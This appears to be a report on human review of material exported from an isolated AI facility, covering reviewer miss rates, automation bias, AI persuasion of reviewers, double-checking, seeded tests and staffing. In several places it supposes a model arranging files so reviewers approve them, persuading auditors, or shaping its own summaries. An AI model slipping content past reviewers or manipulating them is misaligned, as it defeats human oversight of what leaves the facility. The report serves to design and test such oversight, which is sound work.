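No one in a laboratory study is trying to avoid detection, but the US Department of Homeland Security has sent undercover testers through airport checkpoints with mock weapons and explosives. In 2015 ABC News reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests. One tester set off an alarm, and the screener who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back. A 2017 round had a failure rate of around 80 per cent, according to an unnamed source quoted in International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*. The results are classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether screeners had improved or the tests had become easier.

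These testers were trying to beat the checkpoint, so their results apply more to a prepared smuggler than to an honest mistake, and an AI facility faces both. The laboratory studies are a better guide to how often reviewers would miss a secret that a researcher accidentally left in a report. If an insider or a model has arranged a file so that the reviewer will approve it, a miss rate of 80 or 90 per cent is conceivable.

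### Searching documents and code

An export reviewer's work is closer to that of lawyers, who have to find relevant documents among very large numbers of irrelevant ones. In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron measured how well lawyers had done this in a database of about 40,000 documents. The lawyers believed they had found at least three-quarters of the relevant documents, but they had found only about a fifth. They had relied on word searches, and the documents they missed often described the same events in words they had not thought of. The result is a good reason for caution about keyword checks on exports, but it is less relevant to an expert who reads a two-page summary in full.

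Code reviewers also miss flaws that look like ordinary code. In 2013 Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to look for security flaws in a small web application, and none found all the known ones. A reviewer who has approved 200 harmless code changes in a row is probably less alert than these developers, who had good reason to expect flaws.

### Judging what a model wrote

People can be good at correcting a machine's text when they already know what it should say. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent after people had checked notes made by speech recognition. Omissions may be the hardest errors to spot, because the reader has to notice what is missing. A doctor who checks a note has usually just seen the patient. Export reviewers are in a similar position only if they know the project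 well, which is another reason to use subject experts.

Reviewers do worse when they have to work out the truth themselves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible error. They had run generic checks instead of tests designed to reveal whether that particular code was wrong. An export reviewer should therefore not treat a passed virus scan and a clean keyword search as reasons to believe the content is safe.

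A second opinion from a model may not help reviewers catch serious problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises another controlled study, in which expert developers read code with the help of reviews written by a language model. They found more minor problems but no more serious ones, saved no time and felt no more confident. The model's comments had redirected their attention, so it is safer for reviewers to read the file before the comments.

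Researchers call excessive trust in automated advice **automation bias**, and medicine has some of the best measurements of it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, so the model was useful overall. The sources attached to its answers had a mixed effect, however:

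| The model's advice | Without a supporting source | With a supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Right, when the physician was wrong: physician adopts it | 34% | 77% |
| Wrong, when the physician was right: physician resists it | 92% | 35% |

Answers with a supporting source may also have differed from the others in other ways, so the source may not account for the whole gap. But the second row is a serious concern for anyone reviewing an AI-written report with footnotes. Reviewers should open the cited documents, or not count the footnotes as evidence until someone has.

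*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives a lower figure. Pathologists and other medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in tissue was above or below 25 per cent, first alone and then with AI advice. They switched to the AI's answer in 67 of 560 assessments with advice. In 38 of these, about 7 per cent of the 560, their first answer had been right. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but it seemed to make the errors larger.

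The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they already liked AI. Many approval systems let a reviewer approve with one click but require a written explanation for every rejection. A better system would require about the same amount of writing for both.

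### Whether a model could talk a reviewer round

In all of these studies, the machine's output was simply wrong, but a model could also try to persuade the reviewer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first appeared June 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, on how persuasive current models are. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute.

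In the main experiments, members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and could earn bonuses, but the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. In a separate experiment, an AI raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did.

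The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much people changed their views, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with how much of what they had heard was false.

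The experiments are much weaker evidence about trained reviewers. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that an AI could persuade human auditors, but they did not test it. Their participants were online volunteers with no rules to apply and nothing at stake if they were wrong. They were also talking with an AI instructed to persuade them, whereas an export reviewer usually reads a finished file. Knowing more about the issue beforehand reduced the AI's lead over human persuaders, though only from 7.0 to 5.4 points.

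Most of the effect had also faded when the researchers contacted participants again months later. That does little to reduce the risk here, because the persuasion only has to last until the reviewer signs.

Some precautions are easy enough to take without better evidence. Reviewers should not discuss a file with the model that wrote it. The person who requested the file should make the case for releasing it, and staff should remove any argument for release that the model has put in the text. A length limit also reduces the volume of text, on which the AI's advantage seems to depend. Training reviewers to resist persuasion might help too, but the study did not test this, since it coached the debaters and not their audience.

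### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Suppose 10,000 packages are waiting to leave and 10 of them are forbidden. A reviewer misses 20 per cent of forbidden packages and wrongly stops 2 per cent of harmless ones. He catches about 8 of the 10 and also stops about 200 harmless packages. Only about one in 26 of the packages he stops is forbidden, so the staff who check them will find that he was wrong nearly every time. They may press him to stop fewer, which would raise his miss rate.

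If a second, equally good reviewer also reads all 10,000 packages and either reviewer can stop a package, a forbidden package gets through only when both miss it. If their misses are independent, the probability of this is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. A third such reviewer would reduce it to 0.8 per cent.

Misses are rarely independent, because some secrets are hard for everyone to recognise. Suppose a tenth of each reviewer's misses are of this kind. Then 2 per cent of forbidden packages get past everyone, and each reviewer misses another 18 per cent for reasons of his own. Two reviewers together miss about:

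0.02 + 0.18² ≈ 5.2 per cent

The exact figure for two reviewers is 5.3 per cent, because their individual misses can fall only on the 98 per cent of packages outside the 2 per cent that every reviewer misses. Three reviewers together miss about 2.6 per cent, and adding more cannot bring the rate below 2 per cent.

| Reviewers | Missed, if independent | Missed, if a tenth of misses are shared | Missed, if six-tenths are shared | Harmless packages stopped |
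|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 200 |
| 2 | 4% | 5.2% | 13% | 400 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% | 12% | 590 |
| Limit | 0% | 2% | 12% | Nearly all |

The second reviewer is clearly worth having if reviewers share only a tenth of their misses. If they share six-tenths, the second reviewer helps much less and a third reviewer hardly helps at all, but each still adds nearly 200 false alarms.

The benefit also depends on which packages the second reviewer sees. If he checks only the 208 that his colleague stopped, he will clear nearly all the false alarms. But he will also release about 1.6 of the 8 forbidden packages, and the overall miss rate will rise from 20 to 36 per cent. Requiring both reviewers to object before a package is stopped has the same effect.

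### What double checking achieves in hospitals

Hospitals are a good place to study how independent two checkers are, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review of 13 studies, found too little evidence to conclude that two checkers do better than one. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), pairs of nurses found more errors than single nurses did in a simulation, but still missed many.

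The value of a second check depends largely on whether the second nurse judges independently. Westbrook (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Most double checks were "primed", meaning that the first nurse had already given the second information about what she should find. These checks were no better than a single check.

A more recent randomised simulation, with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals and 640 chances to detect a planted error, compared single checks with properly independent double checks. Single checks caught 66.3 per cent of the errors and double checks caught 77.7 per cent. If the two nurses' misses had been fully independent, the pairs would have caught about 89 per cent, so the second check added only about half the improvement that full independence would have given.

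Putting these results into the model above gives a shared portion of about six-tenths, which is the basis for the table's fourth column. Shared blind spots are only part of the explanation. Less experienced nurses did 26 per cent better when checking alone than as the first of two checkers, which suggests that they relied on the colleague who came after them. Pairs did significantly better only when the nurses were experienced. Six-tenths is a rough guess for an AI facility because it comes from a different job, but it is based on a measurement, while one-tenth is an assumption and probably optimistic.

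People also skip the second check or do it carelessly. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, low perceived risk and the lack of an available colleague hindered double-checking. In earlier observations cited in their review, nurses carried out between about half and nearly all of the required checks. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior's work. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with eight planted hazards, hospital staff identified or avoided a median of six hazards but completed a median of only one of the seven steps in the double check.

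Most of these checks compare a label with a written prescription. An export reviewer often has no such reference for the right answer, so two reviewers are more likely to share a mistaken idea of what counts as secret.

### Designing the layers

**Layers should look for different things.** Suppose a program catches half of all forbidden packages, including half of those that every person misses. If a tenth of misses are shared, adding the program to two reviewers cuts the miss rate from 5.2 to 2.6 per cent. A third reviewer would do the same, but the program also halves the miss rate that would remain however many reviewers were added, from 2 per cent to 1. Human reviewers can also divide the work, with one looking only for secrets and the other for content that could be dangerous outside. Fewer people then check for each, so for the most harmful exports it is worth having two people on each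 question.

**The second review should be blind.** Each reviewer should receive the original file without the other's notes or verdict, and record a decision before the two talk. Ideally, neither knows who the other is. If they disagree, the file should stay inside until a third person has looked at it. A senior reviewer should not be able to overrule a junior one alone.

**Instructions should be specific.** In one hospital simulation, adding an explicit instruction to check the patient's identification improved detection of identification errors by 65 percentage points. An export checklist should therefore require the reviewer to open the spreadsheet behind every chart and write down how many rows it has, because "check embedded content" is too easy to tick without looking.

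**Reviewers should rotate.** Rotation makes collusion harder and prevents two people from settling into a routine in which one always relies on the other. Rotating reviewers between subjects is riskier, because someone who moves from chips to biology may lack the expertise the review needs.

**Shifts should be short.** None of these studies establishes how long a person can read technical documents before the miss rate rises. A facility could start with 30-minute blocks separated by other work, and lengthen them if its own tests show no increase in the miss rate. A difficult report may need a longer sitting, since stopping mid-argument can also hurt the review.

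### Seeded tests

A facility can estimate its own miss rate with seeded tests, which hide known forbidden items among the real ones, but a useful estimate takes many seeded items. The middle column below shows the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true miss rate if reviewers miss a fifth of the seeded items. The last column shows the highest miss rate that is still plausible if they catch every one.

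| Seeded items | Likely range if reviewers miss 20% | Highest plausible rate if they miss none |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% to 42% | 14% |
| 50 | 11% to 33% | 6% |
| 100 | 13% to 29% | 3% |
| 400 | 16% to 24% | 0.7% |

Twenty tests can reveal a very high miss rate but little else. About 100 give a usable estimate of a team's miss rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that the rate has risen from 20 to 30 per cent, a facility needs nearly 300 tests in each of the two periods it compares. It needs this many for each kind of forbidden item, because a team that catches every stray password may still miss most research secrets. A small facility should probably concentrate its tests on the one or two kinds that would do the most harm.

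If both reviewers see the same seeded items, the facility can also measure how independent their errors are. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 out of 100. If their misses are independent, both should miss about 4 of the same items. If they share 13, about six-tenths of the misses are shared, and the money for a third reviewer would be better spent on a different kind of check.

The test items have to be realistic. A made-up training recipe, written by someone who knows what a real one looks like, is better than a page marked "secret", and does no harm if it gets out. Someone outside the review team should keep a list of the items' hashes, and staff should check every outgoing disc against it so that a missed item never leaves. The reviewers must not see the list. In 2009 Defense Daily reported that an internal message at the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the airport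 checkpoints, had warned staff about covert testers and described their appearance. An official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes, but it had already compromised the test.

The testers should also be independent of the managers whose work they measure, as the Council on Foreign Relations argued when it criticized the TSA's tests of its own screeners. GAO's *Aviation Security*, testimony from the audit office of the US Congress, describes a better design that the TSA's inspectors introduced in 2016. They brought in staff with statistical expertise and planned the tests so that the findings might apply to airports nationwide. Somebody then has to act on the results. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in 2026 that a classified audit had again found serious weaknesses at checkpoints, but that the report had stalled inside the department responsible for the checkpoints.

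Seeded tests may improve reviewers' performance as well as measure it, because they make forbidden items less rare. Adding 100 to the 10,000 packages in the example raises the share of forbidden items from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that planted targets with feedback reduced misses, but mostly for the kind of target the researchers had planted. Planted cases are also no substitute for a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve cancer detection over having two people screen each image. If the tests make reviewers more alert, the measured rate is valid only while testing continues.

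### Signs that review is decaying

Seeded tests take months to show a decline, but the approval log can give earlier warnings:

- Approval times shrink as the queue grows, although the files are as long as before.
- A 40-page report takes hardly longer to approve than a two-page summary.
- Reviewers stop fewer packages, with no change in what people are asking to export.
- Two supposedly blind reviewers almost never disagree, or one regularly signs within a minute of the other.
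- The written reasons become identical from one package to the next.

If the queue for 40-page reports grows from 20 to 60 and the typical approval time falls from an hour to 15 minutes, a reviewer reading 250 words a minute can cover about 3,750 words, or roughly nine of the 40 pages. The reviewer may have become quicker with practice, so the manager should first have a colleague re-read a few of the approved reports without seeing the original verdicts.

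Asking reviewers for something only a reader could supply is more useful than setting a compulsory minimum reading time, because reviewers can leave a file open while they do something else, and forcing people to slow down did not help in Wolfe's experiments. For example, a reviewer could identify the sentence in the report that came closest to revealing a secret and explain why it is still allowed to leave.

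## Whether people can keep pace with what models produce

A reviewer who reads every sentence has a fairly fixed speed, while a model can write as fast as its owner is willing to pay for. How many reviewers a facility needs depends on how much they have to read, how hard the material is, and how long its recipients are willing to wait.

### The staffing sum

Most adults read English non-fiction silently at 175 to 300 words a minute, with an average of 238, according to a 2019 meta-analysis of 190 studies that Education Progress' *Does reading speed matter?* summarises. If a reviewer reads for six hours a day, which is generous for concentrated work, one person gets through:

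238 words × 60 minutes × 6 hours ≈ 86,000 words, or about 114,000 tokens

Suppose a system writes 10,000 tokens a second, day and night. That makes 864 million tokens a day:

864 million ÷ 114,000 ≈ 7,600 readers

Reading everything once takes about 7,600 readers if they work every day. Because the system also runs at weekends, readers on a five-day week would have to number about 10,600, not counting cover for holidays. Having two people read everything doubles the 7,600 to about 15,000. As a rule of thumb, every four tokens a second require three readers, before allowing for days off.

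A link capped at 10 kilobytes per second can still carry 216 million tokens of text a day. Keeping up with that would take about 1,900 readers.

Reading speed also matters a great deal. The speeds for code and mathematics below are rough guesses, and a facility should time its own reviewers.

| Kind of reading | Tokens per person per day | Readers for 864 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest confirmed speed, 800 words a minute | 384,000 | 2,250 |
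| Fast ordinary reading, 300 words a minute | 144,000 | 6,000 |
| Average, 238 words a minute | 114,000 | 7,600 |
| Slow ordinary reading, 175 words a minute | 84,000 | 10,300 |
| Code, at 300 lines an hour and 10 tokens a line | 18,000 | 48,000 |
| Mathematical proofs, at half an hour per 400-word page | 6,400 | 135,000 |

The top row's speed of 800 words a minute is unrealistic. People have read that fast with comprehension only in a laboratory, where the words appeared one after another at the same spot so that their eyes did not have to move. Nobody could do that for six hours, and an export reviewer often has to go back and reread. Even at that speed, skim reading would take more than 2,000 people.

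### Putting a real output rate into the sum

AI companies do not seem to publish how many tokens a second their internal systems write. The closest public measure is spending. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company with several hundred engineers and no limit on AI spending. By April 2026, the average developer there was using $856 a month of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, up from $42 in July 2025.

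If a million tokens of output cost $25 (an assumed price), $856 buys at most 34 million tokens. The real number must be lower, because part of the money pays for the model's input. For 500 such developers, the ceiling is about 6,600 tokens a second, which would take about 5,000 people to read. The assumed 10,000 tokens a second is therefore reasonable for one busy mid-sized company, though probably high.

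A leading AI developer's models could easily write far more than its staff could read. If the company had 30,000 agents running at once, each averaging 10 tokens a second, it would need about 227,000 people to read everything they write. But the number of agents alone is a poor guide, because agents spend a lot of time waiting for programs to finish, and much of what they write is of no use to anyone outside.

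At any plausible reading speed, people cannot read everything a large system writes, but reviewers only have to read what crosses the boundary. The remaining questions are how much that is and what happens when it grows.

### Why queues build up before staff are fully busy

Files will already be waiting a long time when a reviewer is busy 90 per cent of the time, because they arrive irregularly and some take much longer to read than others. If nothing arrives on Monday morning, the reviewer can't save those idle hours for Monday afternoon, when four reports come in together.

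The simplest standard model has one reviewer, files that arrive at random, and reading times that vary widely around an average. The average wait before anyone opens a file is then:

average reading time × share of time busy ÷ (1 − share of time busy)

With an average reading time of one hour, this gives:

| Reviewer busy | Average wait, in working hours |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
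| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

The wait for inspection grows by three hours when an inspector goes from 50 to 80 per cent busy, and by 80 hours, or more than 13 six-hour days, when the inspector goes from 95 to 99 per cent busy. If every file took exactly an hour to inspect, the waits would be half as long but would grow in the same proportion.

Sharing a queue greatly shortens the wait. If ten reviewers are each busy 90 per cent of the time and any of them can take any file, a file waits only about 40 minutes on average. Export review often can't work this way, because the person who knows which training methods are secret may know nothing about chips. With ten specialists and ten separate queues, the average wait returns to nine hours. This is a good reason to have at least two people who can review each subject, in addition to the need for a second opinion.

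The steep rise in waiting times is dangerous when the number of files is growing. Suppose a reviewer starts out busy 50 per cent of the time and the number of files rises by 10 per cent a month. After five months the average wait is about four hours, which people may complain about but can tolerate. During the eighth month, files start arriving faster than the reviewer can read them, and the backlog grows until the overload ends. A manager who starts recruiting in month five has less than three months to find, vet and train someone.

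Until help arrives, the manager can let files wait, have people read only some of them, or let reviewers approve faster. Waiting keeps the check intact but annoys everyone who needs a file. If people read only a random half of the files, a reviewer who misses 20 per cent of the forbidden files he reads will let through 60 per cent of all forbidden files. Faster approval is the hardest of the three to notice, because the log still shows a person's signature on every file.

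### What happened when AI-written code outran its reviewers

The company that He and colleagues studied did all three. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to complete twice as many pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

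By the end, AI had written about 90 per cent of pull requests. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number per reviewer roughly doubled. The typical pull request had also grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
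| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the change, because the total had tripled. Pull requests that no person reviewed went from 11 to 32 per cent of the total, so their number rose roughly ninefold. The number of reviews with a comment rose by about two-thirds, but the number of reviewers also rose by half. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a more or less fixed amount of careful attention to give, and to have approved the extra work without reading it closely. This is an inference, because a reviewer can also read a pull request carefully and approve it without comment.

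Reviewers still scrutinised AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, allowing for size, the AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review. They also received about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to completion. All code received less review, apparently because of the overall volume.

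The company's developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were not noticeably busier fixing bugs after AI-written changes. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects and incidents.

The study is not evidence that thinner review would be safe at the boundary of an isolated facility. It did not measure missed secrets or planted flaws, and code reviewers mostly check whether a change works. An export also cannot be undone, unlike a bad code change. The study is still relevant for how the organisation behaved under load. The organisation had no attacker to worry about and its reviewers meant well, yet within a year a third of the changes had no human reader. A strict rule that people review every export would prevent the missing reviews, but it would not obviously prevent the silent approvals.

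The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI software in public. A second person reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without signs of AI use, and that share held steady from early 2024. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. For "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the share fell below 30 per cent. It had been only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agents were in use, so part of the difference from other contributors comes from who these people are.

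A smaller piece of evidence comes from *On Autopilot?* (2026), where most pull requests people had written with AI closed without explicit review. Those from developers with little stake in the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. A facility could easily avoid this mistake by scrutinizing unfamiliar requesters more closely, since careful reading is especially worthwhile when they submit polished AI-written files.

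### More writing, fewer releases

Human steps can also slow the work instead of failing. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Autocomplete tools led developers to save 40 per cent more code changes. The cumulative increase was 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with autonomous agents.

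Most of the extra code did not reach users. According to LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026), the amount of code rose by 741 per cent and releases by 20 per cent. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), a later account of the same research, puts the increase in releases at 30 per cent. The number of new apps on app marketplaces rose moderately, but total app use did not rise.

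Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so if human effort became 10 per cent more expensive relative to AI, companies would shift the mix between them by only about 2.5 per cent. Because people and AI are poor substitutes in this work, adding more AI does little to make up for a shortage of people.

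Review is only one possible bottleneck, along with testing, deciding what to build, and finding people who want it. The study therefore can't show how much of the delay was due to reviewers, and it doesn't cover whether they were catching security problems. The result is mildly encouraging for a facility, because output can rise a great deal without a matching rise in finished products, which are mainly what people ask to export.

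AI companies have run into the same limit. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. The pieces of work are also getting larger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that one of Anthropic's models could manage tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours. A reviewer may then have to check a single file containing what would be two days' work for a person.

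### Declassification, where this has already happened

The US government has decades of experience with a very similar problem. Before it opens old secret records to the public, someone has to check that they no longer contain anything harmful. Reviewers traditionally do this page by page and line by line. If a document contains information from several agencies, it goes to each of them in turn, which can take years. (In the queueing example, three reviewers in a row who are each 90 per cent busy take 30 working hours to pass a one-hour file. An AI facility should have its reviewers read in parallel.)

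In 2012 the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress on official secrecy, estimated how many people it would take to review digital records by hand. One intelligence agency was accumulating about a petabyte (a thousand terabytes) of classified data every 18 months, which the Board equated with 20 million four-drawer filing cabinets of text. A full-time reviewer can get through ten cabinets a year, so the agency would need two million reviewers.

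The estimate is uncertain, partly because the Board treated the petabyte as one year's work. If it takes 18 months to build up, 1.3 million reviewers would keep pace. The conversion from bytes to pages is a much larger source of uncertainty. One intelligence agency told the Board that a terabyte holds about 112 million pages, while the American Historical Association reports a State Department figure of about 6.5 million. That is a 17-fold difference, probably because plain text takes up far less space than scanned pages and formatted documents. Even using the State Department's figure, the agency would need tens of thousands of reviewers or more. Staffing estimates for an AI facility should be based on words or tokens, because estimates based on gigabytes could be wrong by a similar factor.

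The American Historical Association reports that the State Department's reviewers can process at most eight million pages a year. The Clinton presidential library holds about 4 terabytes of digital records, the George W. Bush library 80 and the Obama library 250. Reviewing everything in the Obama library would take the department about 200 years. The actual review would take less time because only some of the records need the department's review.

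No single current figure exists for the backlog. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes AI pilot projects and calls for modernisation, but gives no total. The National Security Archive, a research group that campaigns for access to government records, reports that public requests for records at the Bush and Obama libraries cover 311 million pages, which would take 622 years to clear at 500,000 pages a year. It also reports a 12-year backlog at the National Declassification Center, the office that coordinates declassification for the National Archives. The centre finished 664,527 pages between April and June 2025, according to the National Archives' *NARA and Declassification* (2025).

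NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Is Dismantling FOIA* reports that the number of overdue freedom-of-information requests at the State Department also rose, from more than 21,000 to more than 27,000 in a year. Political choices may explain much of the increase, so it is weaker evidence about volume than the library figures are.

When the National Declassification Center opened in 2010, it inherited a backlog of roughly 400 million pages, with a presidential deadline of December 2013. By mid-2013 it had assessed 357 million pages and completed all processing on 118 million, according to Price (2013) in *New From NARA*. But a page could count as processed without anyone having reviewed it. Only a minority of the records went to declassification review, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Declassification of the Historical Backlog*. A facility that reports how many exports it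 has "cleared" should state whether that means a person read them.

More recently, the State Department reduced the number of reviews by letting other agencies release most classified information from 2006 and earlier without asking it first. The change took effect in June 2026 and excludes certain exempt categories, according to ISOO (2026), the office that oversees the classification system. This seems a sensible use of scarce reviewers, because most diplomatic secrets become less sensitive with age. An AI company could do the same with old research, but not with recent work.

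Haste can also make reviewers inconsistent. Blanton (2023) told the US Senate about an email by Colin Powell that the government released twice, ten days apart, with almost completely different passages blacked out. The same reviewer had redacted both versions and, in the rush, had forgotten what he cut the first time. One anecdote doesn't establish an error rate, but it is a good reason to let reviewers look up earlier decisions.

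The most promising result comes from a State Department trial on more than 78,000 diplomatic cables from 1997. Software sorted the cables and sent the uncertain ones to people, who also checked a random sample of the rest. Government Executive (2023) reported that the software's decisions matched those of human reviewers about 96 per cent of the time and that the method cut manual work by up to 63 per cent. The decisions differed on about 3,000 cables, and judging the method's safety would require knowing how many of those the software would have wrongly released.

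The saving is also smaller than the expected growth. The State Department expects to have five times as many cables to review in the coming years, an official told a panel covered by Federal News Network (2026) in an article sponsored by the software company Casepoint. If software removes 63 per cent of that work, people will still have 1.85 times as much to read as they did before the software.

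Declassification is easier than reviewing AI exports in one important respect, because its reviewers are likely to face much less pressure to approve faster. When they fall behind, the records stay secret and the delay hurts historians. At an AI facility, the people waiting are colleagues with deadlines, and some of them may be the reviewers' bosses.

### A facility that exports 200 pages a day

The best argument for human review is that very little of what a model writes has to leave. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the average developer submitted about 44 pull requests in April 2026. At the typical size of 61 lines, that is around 2,700 lines, or perhaps 27,000 tokens. Even if only a tenth of the $856 paid for text that the model wrote, reviewers saw less than 1 per cent of that text. Some very large pull requests would raise the true share, but most of a model's output is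 attempts, intermediate steps and working notes.

Suppose an isolated facility exports five 40-page reports a day, or 200 pages. At 400 words a page, that is 80,000 words. The table starts from a single reading at average speed and adds more realistic conditions one at a time.

| Condition added | Reading per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| One reading at 238 words a minute | 5.6 hours | 0.9 |
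| Two people read everything | 11.2 hours | 1.9 |
| Half speed, because the text is technical | 22.4 hours | 3.7 |
| Reviewers busy only 70% of the time, to keep queues short | 22.4 hours | 5.3 |
| Leave and training take 15% of working days | 22.4 hours | 6.3 |

So the facility needs seven people, which is affordable. Based on the top row alone, a manager would hire one person, who would be busy 93 per cent of the time from the first day and would soon have a backlog. If 40 of the 200 pages were code, at 50 lines a page, the facility would need nine people.

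Seven reviewers can also handle a sudden surge. If 600 pages arrive at once before a deadline, the six at work that day need about two days to read them, provided nothing else comes in. Finding enough experts is harder, because covering five subjects with two experts each takes ten people, and the best candidates are the facility's own researchers, who would rather do research.

If the same facility writes 864 million tokens a day, the reviewers are reading about one token in 8,100. Their workload is manageable because that share is so small, and it would stop being manageable if the share rose. If exports grew by a factor of 3.1, as the number of pull requests did at the software company in little more than a year, the facility would need 20 reviewers. It could probably still afford them, but vetting 13 more people for its most sensitive positions might take longer than the growth did.

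Some uses avoid the problem almost completely because they end in one short decision. A company might have its isolated model spend a week studying 20 candidate battery materials and export only the name of the one to test first. An outside evaluator might need only a pass or fail result for a model. A reviewer can read such an answer in seconds, and it is too short to contain a training recipe. Where users work inside the boundary, as at Los Alamos, most answers never have to leave.

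However, checking an answer for secrets does not show whether it is right. To find out whether the model chose the battery material honestly, someone has to examine the week of work behind the choice or test the material. The same goes for a 40-page report that summarises 10,000 experiments. The effort of checking a report for secrets depends on its length, while checking whether it is true can also take more effort the more work the model did to produce it. Seven people hired to read 200 pages a day will have no time for that, so a facility that wants both checks has to staff them separately.

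## Reducing what people have to read

If the reviewers can't keep up and the facility can't vet more reviewers in time, it has to give them less to read. A cautious facility can start by sending out less text, because reviewers still make every judgement. Larger reductions require programs to make some of those judgements.

### Letting less out

Most of the reasoning text a model writes before it answers can stay inside. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing this text, aggregating results, and extracting only the information needed. They propose this to save capacity on the capped link out of a Weight Enclave, but it also saves reading time. If a model writes 60,000 words of reasoning and a 300-word answer, someone reading 238 words a minute would need over four hours for the reasoning and just over a minute for the answer.

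They also suggest sending out only a high-level experiment plan, which less capable models elsewhere on the SL5 Network would carry out. This makes sense at the inner boundary, because the plan stays behind the air gap. It is a poor idea at the outer boundary, because a short, clear experiment plan may be the kind of research secret that reviewers are supposed to stop from leaving.

Staff may cut the part the reviewer needs to see. If 94 per cent of 2,000 test runs succeed, the 120 failures might all involve the same type of chip. A reviewer who sees only the success rate cannot notice this, and neither can the people outside who rely on that figure.

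Staff can easily test a fixed program that deletes everything before the final answer, but if the model writes its own summary, it controls what the reviewer sees. The facility should therefore keep the full text inside and have reviewers open it for a few randomly chosen exports each week. The reasoning is especially worth keeping because it may show how the model arrived at its answer. Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, puts readable reasoning first in a list of rules that rival states might agree on.

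### Restricting the form

A facility can save more labour by requiring messages to follow a fixed form. Suppose it sends 500 hardware fault reports a day to a maintenance team outside. If each is a paragraph that takes a minute to review, reviewing them all takes more than eight hours a day. If the reports instead consist of a building, a component from a list of 30 and an error code from a list of 200, a program can reject any value that is not on the lists. A person approves the form once and then checks a few reports a week.

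The form also limits how much any single answer can reveal. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits of information:

| Answer | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit |
| One of 20 battery materials | 4.3 bits |
| One of 30 components and one of 200 error codes | 12.6 bits |
| 100 words of plain text | About 4,200 bits |

Like a bandwidth cap, this limit holds even when the reviewer is not paying attention. It applies to each answer separately, so the facility still has to count how many answers a recipient gets.

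Restricted forms work well for questions that people ask repeatedly. They work badly for open-ended research, because somebody has to know the possible answers beforehand. For example, a form with one field can report that the model picked battery material 14, but it has no place for a warning that the material gives off a toxic gas. Adding a box marked "needs discussion" solves this, because ticking it starts an ordinary review of a short text. If staff tick the box on 5 per cent of the 500 fault reports, reviewers have 25 texts to read, but most of the reduction in reading disappears if staff tick it out of habit.

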